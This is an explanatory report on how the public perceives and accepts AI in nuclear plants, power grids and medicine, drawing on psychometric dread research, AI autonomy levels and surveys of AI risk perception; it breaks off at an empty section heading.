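# Public Dread and the Acceptance of AI in Nuclear Plants, Power Grids and Medicine

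## What does it mean to accept AI in critical infrastructure?

Operators of nuclear plants, electricity grids and hospitals are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their work for very different jobs. At Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, AI finds and summarises documents. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, estimated that its staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, and bought the tool to help. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reported that the company likens the tool to a "copilot" and says it is not a "decision-maker". Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test at Purdue University in Indiana, where an automated system moved a control rod without anyone on site touching it. Computers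 in Idaho and Virginia used the rod to adjust the power of a small research reactor. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so pushing it in slows the chain reaction and drawing it out speeds the reaction up.

A pollster who asks whether people accept "AI in nuclear plants" does not distinguish search tools from AI used in operations. Heather Moreno, a county supervisor near Diablo Canyon, told The Markup that the plant's search tool looked like a good first step, but her approval depended on the plant not using it for operations.

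Since the 1970s, psychologists studying how people judge hazards have found that a hazard's death toll explains those judgements less well than how dreadful and how unfamiliar the hazard seems. Whether this also holds for AI in reactors, grids and hospitals depends on what people think they are accepting or rejecting, so the terms need careful definition.

### Critical infrastructure and its risks

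The definition of critical infrastructure in American law dates from 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that this wording is still law and that the federal government organises its work around 16 sectors. A State of Maine list puts nuclear reactors in their own sector, separate from energy and healthcare. The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines critical infrastructure by the services that depend on it. A facility, network or system is critical if an essential service needs it, and a service is essential if it is crucial to the vital functions of society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The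 directive's annex names electricity producers, grid operators, healthcare providers and data centre providers.

Officials have had trouble deciding what counts as critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams. Nuclear plants, power grids and medical care qualify under any of these definitions.

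The American definition is based on how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is, so a place on the list is a poor guide to danger. Risk depends on both, and the European Union's directive defines it as the potential for loss or disruption, expressed as a combination of the size of the loss and its likelihood. From here on, actual risk means the best available estimate of both, together with the uncertainty around them.

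The simplest way to combine the probability of an accident with its death toll is to multiply them. Suppose one technology kills one person every year, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a thousand people at once. Each has an expected toll of one death a year. Many people would still rather live near the first, and they aren't necessarily miscalculating, because a thousand deaths in one town may do harm that a thousand scattered deaths would not.

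Perceived risk is how dangerous people say something is when asked. It can be higher or lower than the actual risk. When it differs from the experts' estimate, the public is not necessarily wrong, because that estimate may rest on very little evidence. This is currently a problem for AI in reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards and technical guidance for the nuclear industry worldwide. Its *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) describes most proposed applications as still in the pilot phase. Pilots do not produce the long operating record that analysts need to count failures.

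### Tolerating, supporting and using

Acceptance is willingness to tolerate, support or use a technology, and a person may be willing to do one but not another. For example, a man whose local hospital uses AI to read chest scans before a radiologist does might tell a pollster that he opposes AI in hospitals. If he develops a persistent cough a month later, he might still sign a consent form that mentions the software and have the scan, without complaining or looking for another hospital. He would then have opposed the system in a poll, used it as a patient and tolerated it as a citizen. These responses can be consistent, since he may think the software is worse than a second radiologist but better than a three-week wait.

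Researchers use the word "acceptance" in different ways. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found many overlapping terms. It distinguishes perception (how people interpret what AI does), attitude (how favourably they evaluate it), opinion (the judgement they put into words) and trust, and defines acceptance as the behavioural willingness to use AI. By that definition, a patient who is willing to use medical software accepts it, whatever he told a pollster. "Trust" is the term used most in the literature. It appears more than a hundred times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers are specifically about trust.

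Defining acceptance as use works reasonably well in medicine, where a patient can often refuse, ask for a human or go elsewhere. It works badly for a grid, because a household cannot take only the electricity that humans dispatched, so we cannot infer its view of the operator's software from its consumption. People who live near a reactor do not use the AI inside it, but they can object at a hearing, in an election or in court. For grids and nuclear plants, acceptance is therefore a matter of tolerance and support, which are harder to observe than use.

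Silence in particular is weak evidence of acceptance, because people can only tolerate something they know about. At Diablo Canyon, even the state-appointed committee that reviews the plant's safety learned of the AI deal from the press, its lawyer told The Markup. The committee then looked into the tool and had no safety concerns. But people in the surrounding towns were unlikely to have known about the deal any sooner, so the absence of protest in those first weeks shows very little about whether they accepted it.

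### From advice to control

Advisory AI informs a human who makes the decision. Closed-loop AI acts on a physical system without a human approving each action. There are steps between the two, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has numbered for reactors, and the IAEA uses this scheme as its point of reference. Level 0 means no AI. AI assists human decisions at Level 1, augments them at Level 2, makes decisions under human supervision at Level 3, and makes them without human intervention at Level 4.

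Most of the argument will be about Level 3, because "supervision" can mean two things. The supervisor may have to approve every action, which keeps the system advisory in practice, or may only watch a screen and be able to press stop, in which case the system runs in a closed loop. The top of the scale is also ambiguous. The Commission has an older set of levels for automation in general, and at its highest level, autonomous operation, humans can still step in, whereas at Level 4 of the AI scheme they do not. A survey question about "fully autonomous" AI could therefore refer to either.

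In the Purdue test, the team connected the reactor to a digital twin, a computer model that follows the state of the real machine. Computers calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move to smooth out small fluctuations in power, then sent the instruction to Indiana, where the rod moved. The researchers first used an ordinary digital control loop, then made it more autonomous with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. It is unclear how much of the rod's movement the learned model itself determined. Idaho National Laboratory places the model inside software that simulates the reactor's physics, whereas Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model as doing the simulating. In both accounts, the reactor's own safety controls could override the system's instructions.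 The system was a closed loop, but a modest one that controlled a single auxiliary rod in a low-power reactor.

Staff in a grid control room must keep supply equal to demand from second to second. An advisory AI might forecast tomorrow's wind output and leave the dispatcher to decide how many gas plants to hold ready. A more automated system would propose a specific switching action to relieve an overloaded line, then wait for the dispatcher to confirm it. Under closed-loop control, the software sends the command to the switch without waiting for confirmation.

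In a hospital, an advisory system might flag a patient whose vital signs suggest sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), and a doctor would decide whether to start antibiotics. A closed-loop system might read a patient's blood sugar every few minutes and adjust the insulin pump, while a nurse watches the ward.

Infrastructure already relies on machines that act alone, so the main change with AI is the use of a learned model in the control loop. Protective relays disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, and a reactor's protection system inserts the control rods without waiting for an operator's approval. Those devices follow fixed rules that an engineer can read and test, whereas a learned model gets its behaviour from data. The IAEA warns that deep learning models, the large layered networks behind much of current AI, have internal logic that is hard to monitor directly,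 which may limit their use where a plant needs formal verification.

AI that only gives advice can still do harm if people believe it when it is wrong. Trey Lauderdale, whose company Atomic Canyon makes the Diablo Canyon tool, told The Markup that searching carries no real risk, because a worker who cannot find a document can fall back on the old way of looking. His argument covers visible failures, but not a summary that is wrong and looks right. The Markup points out that the underlying document stays unaltered, but this protects the plant only if somebody reads it.

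AI still has a mainly advisory role in US power reactors. According to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which relays reporting by *IEEE Spectrum*, most of the country's 94 reactors have adopted AI in some form, but the language models are not used in plant operations.

### Three different worries

People can give the same answer to a survey question about AI while worrying about different things. Suppose a survey asks, "How worried are you about AI and the power grid?" and three respondents answer "very." One pictures software switching lines by itself. Another has read that criminals use AI to find holes in a utility's computers. The third worries that the data centre being built outside town will raise her electricity bill.

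The subject here is AI used within infrastructure. Attackers' use of AI is a separate security issue that would worry people even if no utility installed AI of its own. Data centres are infrastructure built to serve AI, and disputes over them are more about electricity, land and water than the reliability of any model. Both still affect what people say about AI in a plant or control room.

Even well-informed people who are asked about one AI issue can answer about another. When The Markup asked California lawmakers about the search tool at Diablo Canyon, State Senator John Laird, who represents the area, replied in part that "as AI integration expands, so does its energy demand," which is a point about data centres. His colleague Henry Stern spoke of AI tools for better grid management, but the search tool does not manage the grid.

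Promoters deliberately link the use of AI in infrastructure with the infrastructure that powers AI. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that a US Department of Energy scientist told an IAEA symposium of a "virtuous cycle" in which nuclear energy powers AI and AI shapes nuclear energy. The two categories do sometimes overlap. Under the EU's AI Act, AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water counts as high-risk, and one of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, which may itself serve AI.

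### Dread, and how much direct evidence there is

The rest of this report uses three ideas from the study of risk. Dread is the factor in people's risk ratings that combines catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, lack of control and gut fear. Unknown risk is the factor that combines how far a hazard is new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood by scientists or the people exposed. Social amplification of risk is the theory that media, institutions and groups strengthen or weaken the signals the public receives about a hazard.

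An AI that moves control rods has features that could cause both dread and a sense of unknown risk, while a search tool has few of them. Surveys and experiments can test whether people respond this way, but researchers have studied some uses of AI much more than others.

Biały and colleagues counted 26 studies on healthcare, about a tenth of their collection and more than for any other sector except security, which had 29. But nearly 60 per cent of all the studies were surveys, so the literature as a whole has better evidence on what people say about AI than on what they do when a clinic offers it.

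There is little direct evidence on public attitudes to AI in the power grid. The review's table of topics has no category for electricity or any other form of energy. Such studies may still exist, because the team searched with general phrases such as "public attitudes" and "artificial intelligence", which could easily miss a paper about smart-grid customers. But if researchers had studied the grid closely, the review's collection of 251 items would include more of that work. Claims about the grid therefore rest partly on direct findings and partly on analogy with how people regard AI elsewhere.

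There is almost no direct evidence of whether the public accepts AI in nuclear plants. The closest is The Markup's round of calls, which reached a few state legislators and three of the five county supervisors. Most of them viewed one advisory tool at one plant favorably, but these officials were not chosen as a sample of the public. We can only infer what ordinary people would think of an AI that moves control rods from their views of nuclear power and of AI, and that inference fails if they see the combination as worse, or better, than its parts.

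## How do researchers measure dread?

Psychologists measure dread with questionnaires. They ask people to rate dozens of hazards on several scales, average the answers for each hazard, and use statistics to look for a few factors that could explain the averages. Researchers developed this method, called the psychometric paradigm, because they were dissatisfied with an engineer's attempt to work out, without asking people, which risks they accept.

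### Starr's accident records

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, published a study of how much risk a society will accept in return for a given benefit. He assumed that society had already reached an acceptable balance for each technology by trial and error, and that past data would show it. He therefore compared deaths from activities such as driving, flying and supplying electricity with estimates of each activity's worth in dollars, and did not ask people to rate the risks.

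Starr concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got different curves. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit raised to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve was fitted to only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had no benefit figure for natural hazards and had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit. Two lines with such different slopes cross, so the data don't support a constant ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks, such as a thousand to one.

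The benefit figures were also questionable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the whole output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries was only about $100 per person. Starr had presented his results cautiously, and his critics agreed that choice and control seem to matter. Their more basic objection was that accident records measure how dangerous an activity was, but people accept or refuse a risk based on how dangerous it seems to them.

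### Asking people instead

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a survey that asked people directly. The 76 respondents were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and members' husbands. The survey covered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power.

Some respondents judged only the risk of dying from each item, and others judged only its benefits to society. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice the risk or benefit. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer it would have to be. Finally, everyone rated all 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine scales, including how voluntary the risk is, how well science understands it, and whether people can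 think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction".

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. They kept the hazards and nearly all the wording, and compared their results with the original ones. In 1978, respondents had judged the risk too high in half of all cases, acceptable in 40 per cent and lower than it needed to be in 10 per cent. A hazard's average dread rating had a correlation of 0.64 with its perceived risk. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise in perfect step, 0 that they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 that one falls in perfect step as the other rises.) Severity, meaning how likely a mishap is to be fatal, correlated about as strongly with perceived risk, but voluntariness had a correlation of only 0.08. This doesn't refute Starr, who was writing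 about which risks people accept rather than which ones they think are large, but it did shift attention from voluntariness to dread.

The order in which people rank the 30 hazards by perceived risk changed little between 1978 and 2013. The two rankings correlated at 0.83, even though Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 sample was more varied and its members agreed with each other less.

### From ratings to a map

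The researcher first takes the mean of everyone's answers on each scale for each hazard, which reduces thousands of ratings to a table with 30 rows, one per hazard, and nine columns, one per scale. The rest of the analysis uses only these means.

Next the researcher correlates the columns with each other. Many of the nine scales overlap, so together they provide fewer than nine separate pieces of information. In the 2013 data, hazards rated as well understood by science also tended to be rated as well understood by the people exposed to them (a correlation of 0.85), and hazards that people dreaded tended to be rated as likely to be fatal (0.75).

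Factor analysis looks for a smaller set of numbers that carries most of the same information. The version in these studies first puts every scale on a common footing, by subtracting its mean over the 30 hazards and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far the hazards spread around that mean. If *z*₁ to *z*₉ are a hazard's nine adjusted ratings, its score on a factor is a weighted sum:

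*F* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₉*z*₉

The computer finds the weights that spread the 30 hazards' scores as widely as possible. The squared weights must sum to one, because otherwise the spread could be increased without limit just by using larger weights. The computer then finds a second set of weights that spreads the hazards' scores as widely as possible while keeping the new scores uncorrelated with the first ones.

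Each of the nine adjusted scales has a variance of 1, so their total variance is 9. In 2013 one factor accounted for 4.23 of this, or 47 per cent, and the other for 3.31, or 37 per cent. In 1978 the shares were 59 and 21 per cent. These percentages measure how well two numbers summarise nine average ratings, not how much of people's fear the factors explain. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the two factors to predict average perceived risk, the factors explained 60 per cent of its variance.

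Researchers name the factors themselves, based on the loadings, which are the correlations between each scale and each factor. In 2013 one factor had loadings of 0.90 for gut dread, 0.85 for killing many people at once, 0.67 for fatal consequences, 0.65 for involuntary exposure and −0.88 for personal control. This is recognisably the dread factor as psychologists now describe it. The other, the unknown factor, correlated with poor knowledge, delayed harm and newness.

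The 1978 result was less tidy than the version now familiar. Gut dread loaded on both factors, at 0.60 on the one later called "dread" and 0.67 on the one later called "unknown". Likelihood of death dominated the dread factor, with a loading of 0.91, and voluntariness was almost unrelated to it. The familiar version emerged from the larger surveys that followed, and Slovic made it famous with a 1987 review article in *Science*. The article had no new sample, and its map used earlier ratings of 81 hazards on 18 scales, including the threat to future generations and how fairly a hazard's risks and benefits are shared. Several studies in this period also found a further factor, the number of people exposed.

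### Nuclear power, X-rays and electric power

Researchers map hazards by plotting the dread score on one axis and the unknown score on the other. Three of the original 30 items relate to nuclear plants, medicine and the grid, and their average ratings from 2013 show why they appear at different points on the map.

| Scale (meaning of 1 → 7) | Nuclear power | X-rays | Electric power | Mean of all 30 |
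|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary → involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 | 4.24 | 2.85 |
| Immediate → delayed harm | 4.39 | 5.74 | 3.62 | 3.59 |
| Known → unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 3.89 | 3.23 | 2.99 |
| Known → unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.26 | 2.40 |
| Uncontrollable → controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.08 | 4.32 |
| New → old | 3.73 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.33 |
| Kills one at a time → many at once | 5.97 | 2.01 | 3.65 | 3.19 |
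| Calm → dread | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| Certain not to be fatal → certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.19 | 3.97 | 4.16 |

Nuclear power scored as the least voluntary, least controllable, most dreaded and most certain to be fatal of all 30 items. It ranked second, narrowly behind commercial aviation, for killing many people at once. X-rays scored lowest on that scale and highest for delayed harm.

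The published averages and loadings are enough to calculate each hazard's approximate position, measured in standard deviations from the average hazard. Nuclear power scores 2.9 on dread and 0.8 on unknown. X-rays are close to average on dread (−0.2) but fairly high on unknown (1.1). Electric power is close to average on both, at 0.3 on dread and 0.2 on unknown. Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but they are about three standard deviations apart on dread.

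Nuclear power used to be an outlier on both the dread and unknown axes. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth out of 30 on the unknown axis, but people still dreaded it. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for a precise comparison, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The results still raise the possibility that a technology can become familiar without becoming less frightening.

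Among these 30 items, the better-known hazards had higher perceived risk once dread was held constant. This contradicts the natural assumption that hazards higher on the unknown axis seem riskier. The choice of items may partly explain the result, because the list includes smoking, handguns and firefighting, whose dangers most people understand.

*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compares how several groups ranked 30 items from most to least risky. The League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power 1st, electric power 18th and X-rays 22nd. Experts put the three in the opposite order, with X-rays 7th, electric power 9th and nuclear power 20th. The experts' judgements closely followed estimates of annual deaths. Ordinary respondents could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but their judgements of "risk" also reflected other things,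 such as the potential for catastrophe.

A hazard's position on the map also depends on the questions researchers ask. If they ask people how similar two hazards are, instead of using rating scales, the answers don't match the map. People judge homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the scales are very different from theirs. In one such study, people judged nuclear power and non-nuclear electric power to be quite similar, perhaps because both produce electricity.

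### Dread and the wish for regulation

Governments became interested in this work because dread seemed to predict what people wanted done. According to Slovic and colleagues, the dread factor mattered most to laypeople. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier they judged the hazard, and the more they wanted its risk reduced and strict regulation used to reduce it. Slovic's 1987 article mapped this finding, using larger dots for the hazards that people most wanted regulated, and the dots grew towards the dread end. The evidence was this visible pattern rather than a correlation coefficient. Experts' judgements of risk were much less closely related to either factor.

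Studies have also correlated perceived risk with answers to a closely related question, how much safer people want a hazard to be. The questionnaire described an unacceptable risk as one that called for serious action, such as legislation. In 1978, the correlation between perceived risk and desired risk reduction was 0.75 among people who had earlier rated benefits and 0.66 among those who had rated risks. Slovic and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 in ratings from 95 people.

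The 2013 replication did not reproduce this result. The two correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Respondents gave handguns the highest perceived risk of any item but, on average, wanted almost no change in that risk. They also wanted skiing, which they rated a middling risk, to be 7 to 12 times safer. These answers suggest that many people struggled with the question, which a pilot test had already shown to be tiring. Another possibility is that Americans had come to see handguns and cigarettes as dangers that the people involved choose for themselves. Nuclear power still fitted the old pattern, as respondents judged it very risky and wanted it to be about two and a half times safer.

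The early surveys therefore offer good support for a link between dread and the wish for regulation. The later survey, which had no questions specifically about regulation, offers less. Surveys of this kind cannot show whether such wishes become law.

### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg and others have argued that the method makes dread look more powerful than it is. Averaging people's ratings removes their disagreements before the analysis begins, so the factors only have to explain the differences between hazards. To show how much this can matter, suppose four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7, with dread given first and perceived risk second.

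| Invented ratings (dread, risk) | Power mower | Dam | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 1 | 2, 6 | 7, 3 |
| Ben | 1, 5 | 6, 2 | 7, 7 |
| Carla | 5, 1 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Dev | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 3, 7 |
| **Average** | **3, 3** | **4, 4** | **5, 5** |

Average perceived risk rises from 3 to 4 to 5 along with average dread, so the correlation between the averages is 1. Across the 12 individual pairs of ratings, however, the correlation is just 0.14, so dread explains about 2 per cent of the variance in perceived risk (the square of the correlation). An analyst who saw only the averages in the bottom row would conclude that dread explains all of it. Within any one column the correlation is zero, so knowing that Carla dreads the mower more than Ana does doesn't help us predict which of them thinks it riskier.

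The same thing happens in real data, but to a lesser degree. Slovic and colleagues went back to the ratings from their 95 respondents and calculated the correlations with perceived risk both ways.

| Correlation with perceived risk | Across 30 hazards, using averages | Across people within one hazard, mean of 30 | Across people, nuclear power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
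| Likelihood of death | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Desired risk reduction | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Squaring the figures for dread shows that it accounts for 46 per cent of the variance between hazards, but only about 4 per cent of the variance between people judging a typical hazard and 6 per cent between people judging nuclear power.

They replied that correlations between individuals are bound to be lower, for reasons that have little to do with the theory. People tick the wrong box or get tired, and some avoid the ends of any scale while others use them freely. Averaging smooths out these quirks, but they remain in a study of individuals. Agreement also lowers correlations. If everyone gives nuclear power a 7 for dread, the dread scale cannot correlate with anything, even if dread is the only reason everyone thinks nuclear power is risky.

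A fair test needs participants who disagree. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1982 survey about nuclear power whose 367 respondents included Sierra Club members, students, carwash attendants, Rotary Club members and nuclear engineers. When comparing individuals, the survey found many of the same relationships that earlier studies had found when comparing hazards.

Noise is part of the explanation, as the reply argues, but it can't be all of it. The same respondents, answering just as carelessly, produced an average correlation of 0.43 between perceived risk and desired risk reduction, more than twice the figure for dread. Slovic and colleagues claimed only "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals. The map is a reasonable guide to which hazards a population will find frightening, but a poor one to which individuals will object to a power station.

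### One hazard at a time

Researchers can also apply factor analysis to individuals' answers about a single hazard. They treat each respondent as a row of the table and look for factors in how people's answers differ. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) did this with American survey data on COVID-19, COVID-19 vaccines, the mpox outbreak and mpox vaccines, using the usual nine scales.

Part of the old structure appeared again. Catastrophic impact, gut dread and fatal consequences grouped together every time, and so did being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists. But lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four subjects.

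The scales for choice and control belonged mainly with the unknown factor in 1978 but had moved closer to dread by 2013. Feeling a lack of choice and control may therefore be a separate complaint that sometimes accompanies dread. For example, someone might feel calm about a vaccine but still resent being ordered to take it. A single dread score would hide that complaint.

### A thousand hazards

In the classic surveys, researchers chose the hazards themselves and used 30, or at most a few hundred. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, built the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk. They started with more than 10,000 English nouns and verbs and kept those that human raters, assisted by software, judged to be possible risks. The list includes vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence.

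One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were on a scale from −100 to 100. Another 2,360 people rated them on the nine classic scales. Each person saw only a fraction of the items. The survey ended in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

Two factors again summarised most of the variation in the nine scales, almost 80 per cent, but one factor accounted for nearly all of that. It combined dread and fatality with some of the scales that should have belonged to the unknown factor, such as newness, and it correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The next factor was barely stronger than the three after it. The map with two axes may therefore depend partly on which hazards are chosen. With a thousand hazards, dread still stands out, but the unknown axis is largely no longer separate.

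Hussain and colleagues then asked whether a computer could predict perceived risk from language alone. They used embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. A program learns these numbers from the words that tend to appear near each word in large amounts of text, so words with related meanings get similar lists. The team also made an embedding from free associations, in which people see a word and reply with the words that come to mind. They trained each model on some of the hazards and tested it on others.

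The nine survey scales explained 81.8 per cent of the variance in average perceived risk. The free-association embedding explained 74.9 per cent, and the embeddings made from text explained between about 68 and 72 per cent. Combining text and free associations explained 79.4 per cent, close to the survey's figure. Adding free associations to the survey scales raised the total to 91 per cent, so the free-association embedding contained information that the nine scales had missed.

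To find out what information the survey missed, the researchers compared its errors with existing lists that rate words by emotional tone, frequency and concreteness. Some of the missing information concerned how common or familiar a word is, and some concerned feeling. The classic scales measure dread but not disgust, sadness, joy or simple liking.

The study is large, but Sjöberg's criticism still applies to it because all its figures concern average ratings. A model that explains 91 per cent of the variance between hazards may still predict one person's view of a particular hazard very poorly.

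### Liking and disliking

The affect heuristic is a theory that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by how much they like or dislike it overall. Someone who likes a technology will judge it safe and useful, and someone who dislikes it will judge it dangerous and not much use. In the real world, risk and benefit often go together, since people rarely put up with a dangerous activity that does them no good. A strong tendency to see them as opposites would therefore be a sign that feeling is influencing people's judgements.

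Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson published the best-known experiment in 2000. They gave students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described only the risks or only the benefits, as either high or low, and the students rated both the risks and the benefits. Information about one tended to change their rating of the other. For example, students who read that nuclear power had great benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risk, although the text didn't mention risk.

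The students may have been reasoning sensibly, perhaps assuming that nobody would rely so heavily on a dangerous technology. That explanation is harder to apply to another experiment by the same team, in which the tendency to rate risk lower when benefit was rated higher grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, as we would expect if a fast feeling fills in for slower thought.

Average perceived risk and average perceived benefit had little relationship in the 1978 survey and none in the 2013 survey. But in both surveys different people rated the risks and the benefits, so the results could not show whether a person's liking for an activity affected both judgments. Slovic and colleagues describe an analysis of individuals that found several types of respondent. Some saw the beneficial activities as safe and the less beneficial ones as risky, as the affect heuristic predicts. Others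 saw the same activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Averaging the two types together would tend to cancel out the pattern.

The affect heuristic also makes dread scores harder to interpret. A correlation between dread and perceived risk doesn't prove that dread makes a hazard seem riskier, because a general dislike of nuclear power could lead someone to rate it high on both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time and see what else changes, as Finucane and her colleagues did. Most of the evidence behind the map, however, consists of ratings that people gave in a single sitting.

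## Where does AI fall on the map of dread?

On the psychometric scales, people rate AI as unusually unknown but only moderately dreaded. That result comes mainly from one survey, which asked about a chatbot. For uses where lives are more directly at stake, the evidence comes from a different kind of survey, in which people rated the risk directly.

The Basel Risk Norms, the set of 1,004 hazards, include "artificial intelligence" but are of limited help in placing it on the map. Hussain and colleagues use AI as an example of an item and analyse the set as a whole, so their article does not show where AI falls. Their raters saw only the term "artificial intelligence", with no description of how it would be used. The ratings also predate ChatGPT, so AI's score is now mainly useful as a baseline for later surveys.

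### Chatbots among digital hazards

For *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, in April 2025 about seven digital hazards, including generative AI. The workers rated each hazard's overall risk from 1 to 7 and then answered nine more questions about it. The average of five answers gave a dread score, and the average of the other four gave an "unknown" score.

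| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least known of the seven hazards. It ranked fourth on dread, and people rated only browsing the internet as less risky overall. Carbone and colleagues place it in the map's corner of high dread and high unknown risk, but its dread score is only slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, as are those of five other hazards.

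This dread score also leaves out whether a technology could kill many people at once, which matters a great deal for infrastructure. The Italian version replaces that classic question with one about whether few or many people are exposed, and a popular chatbot could score high on that question without ever having hurt anyone. The researchers defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or video, with ChatGPT as an example, so we can't infer from the ratings how much the same workers would dread an AI that controls a reactor.

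Computer expertise did little to make AI seem better known. The researchers sorted the workers into four groups by their ratings, and generative AI was the least known hazard in every group, even the one that rated its own expertise highest, where 78 per cent worked in IT.

Workers who dreaded generative AI more also tended to judge it riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards, whereas the unknown score was almost unrelated to perceived risk (−0.05). The dread correlation is also higher than the 0.24 that Slovic and colleagues found across individuals for nuclear power, although the newer study averaged five questions, which probably removed some of the noise that weakened the older figure. If the pattern holds for other kinds of AI, making a system more familiar won't necessarily make it seem safer.

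### Seventy-one statements about the future

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of uses in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 1,100 people in Germany short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI carries out medical diagnoses". The sample resembled the German population in age, gender, education and employment. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement received about 230 sets of ratings.

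People rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. The researchers called this last rating "value" and converted all the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The survey had no dread scale, so it can show which uses alarm people but not whether dread is the reason.

On average, people thought the developments were fairly likely (13), risky (35), not particularly useful (−5) and undesirable (−20). Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive average value. Some of this negativity comes from the choice of statements, which included "AI is misused by criminals" and "AI destroys humanity".

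Brauner and colleagues then used each statement's average risk (*R*) and benefit (*B*) to predict its average value (*V*). In points on their scale, the result was:

*V* = 1.4 − 0.504*R* + 0.710*B*

For example, "AI decides on medical treatments" had an average risk rating of 45.9 and an average benefit rating of 5.8. The equation predicts a value of about −18, and the actual average was −15. Across all 71 statements, risk and benefit together explained 96.4 per cent of the variance in value. Adding an interaction between the two gave similar weights (−0.490 and 0.672), and the interaction had no reliable effect.

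How likely people thought an AI development was had almost no relationship with how they valued it (a correlation of 0.05). For instance, they thought AI would probably supervise their private lives, and they strongly disliked the idea. The fact that people expect a technology is therefore no evidence that they accept it.

The figure of 96.4 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it describes averages and the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting. Many of the statements also imply a judgement. For example, "AI improves our health" describes a good outcome rather than a use of AI, so a respondent who dislikes every medical application could still welcome that outcome.

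The verdicts built into the statements also make the link between perceived risk and benefit harder to interpret. Statements that people rated as riskier tended to get lower benefit ratings (a correlation of −0.52), and Gabbiadini (2024) likewise found that the perceived social risk and social value of AI were inversely related. Brauner and colleagues interpret this pattern as a cognitive bias consistent with the affect heuristic. But criminal misuse of AI is both dangerous and useless to its victims, so some of the correlation may reflect the statements rather than raters' bias.

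### Death, politics and diagnosis

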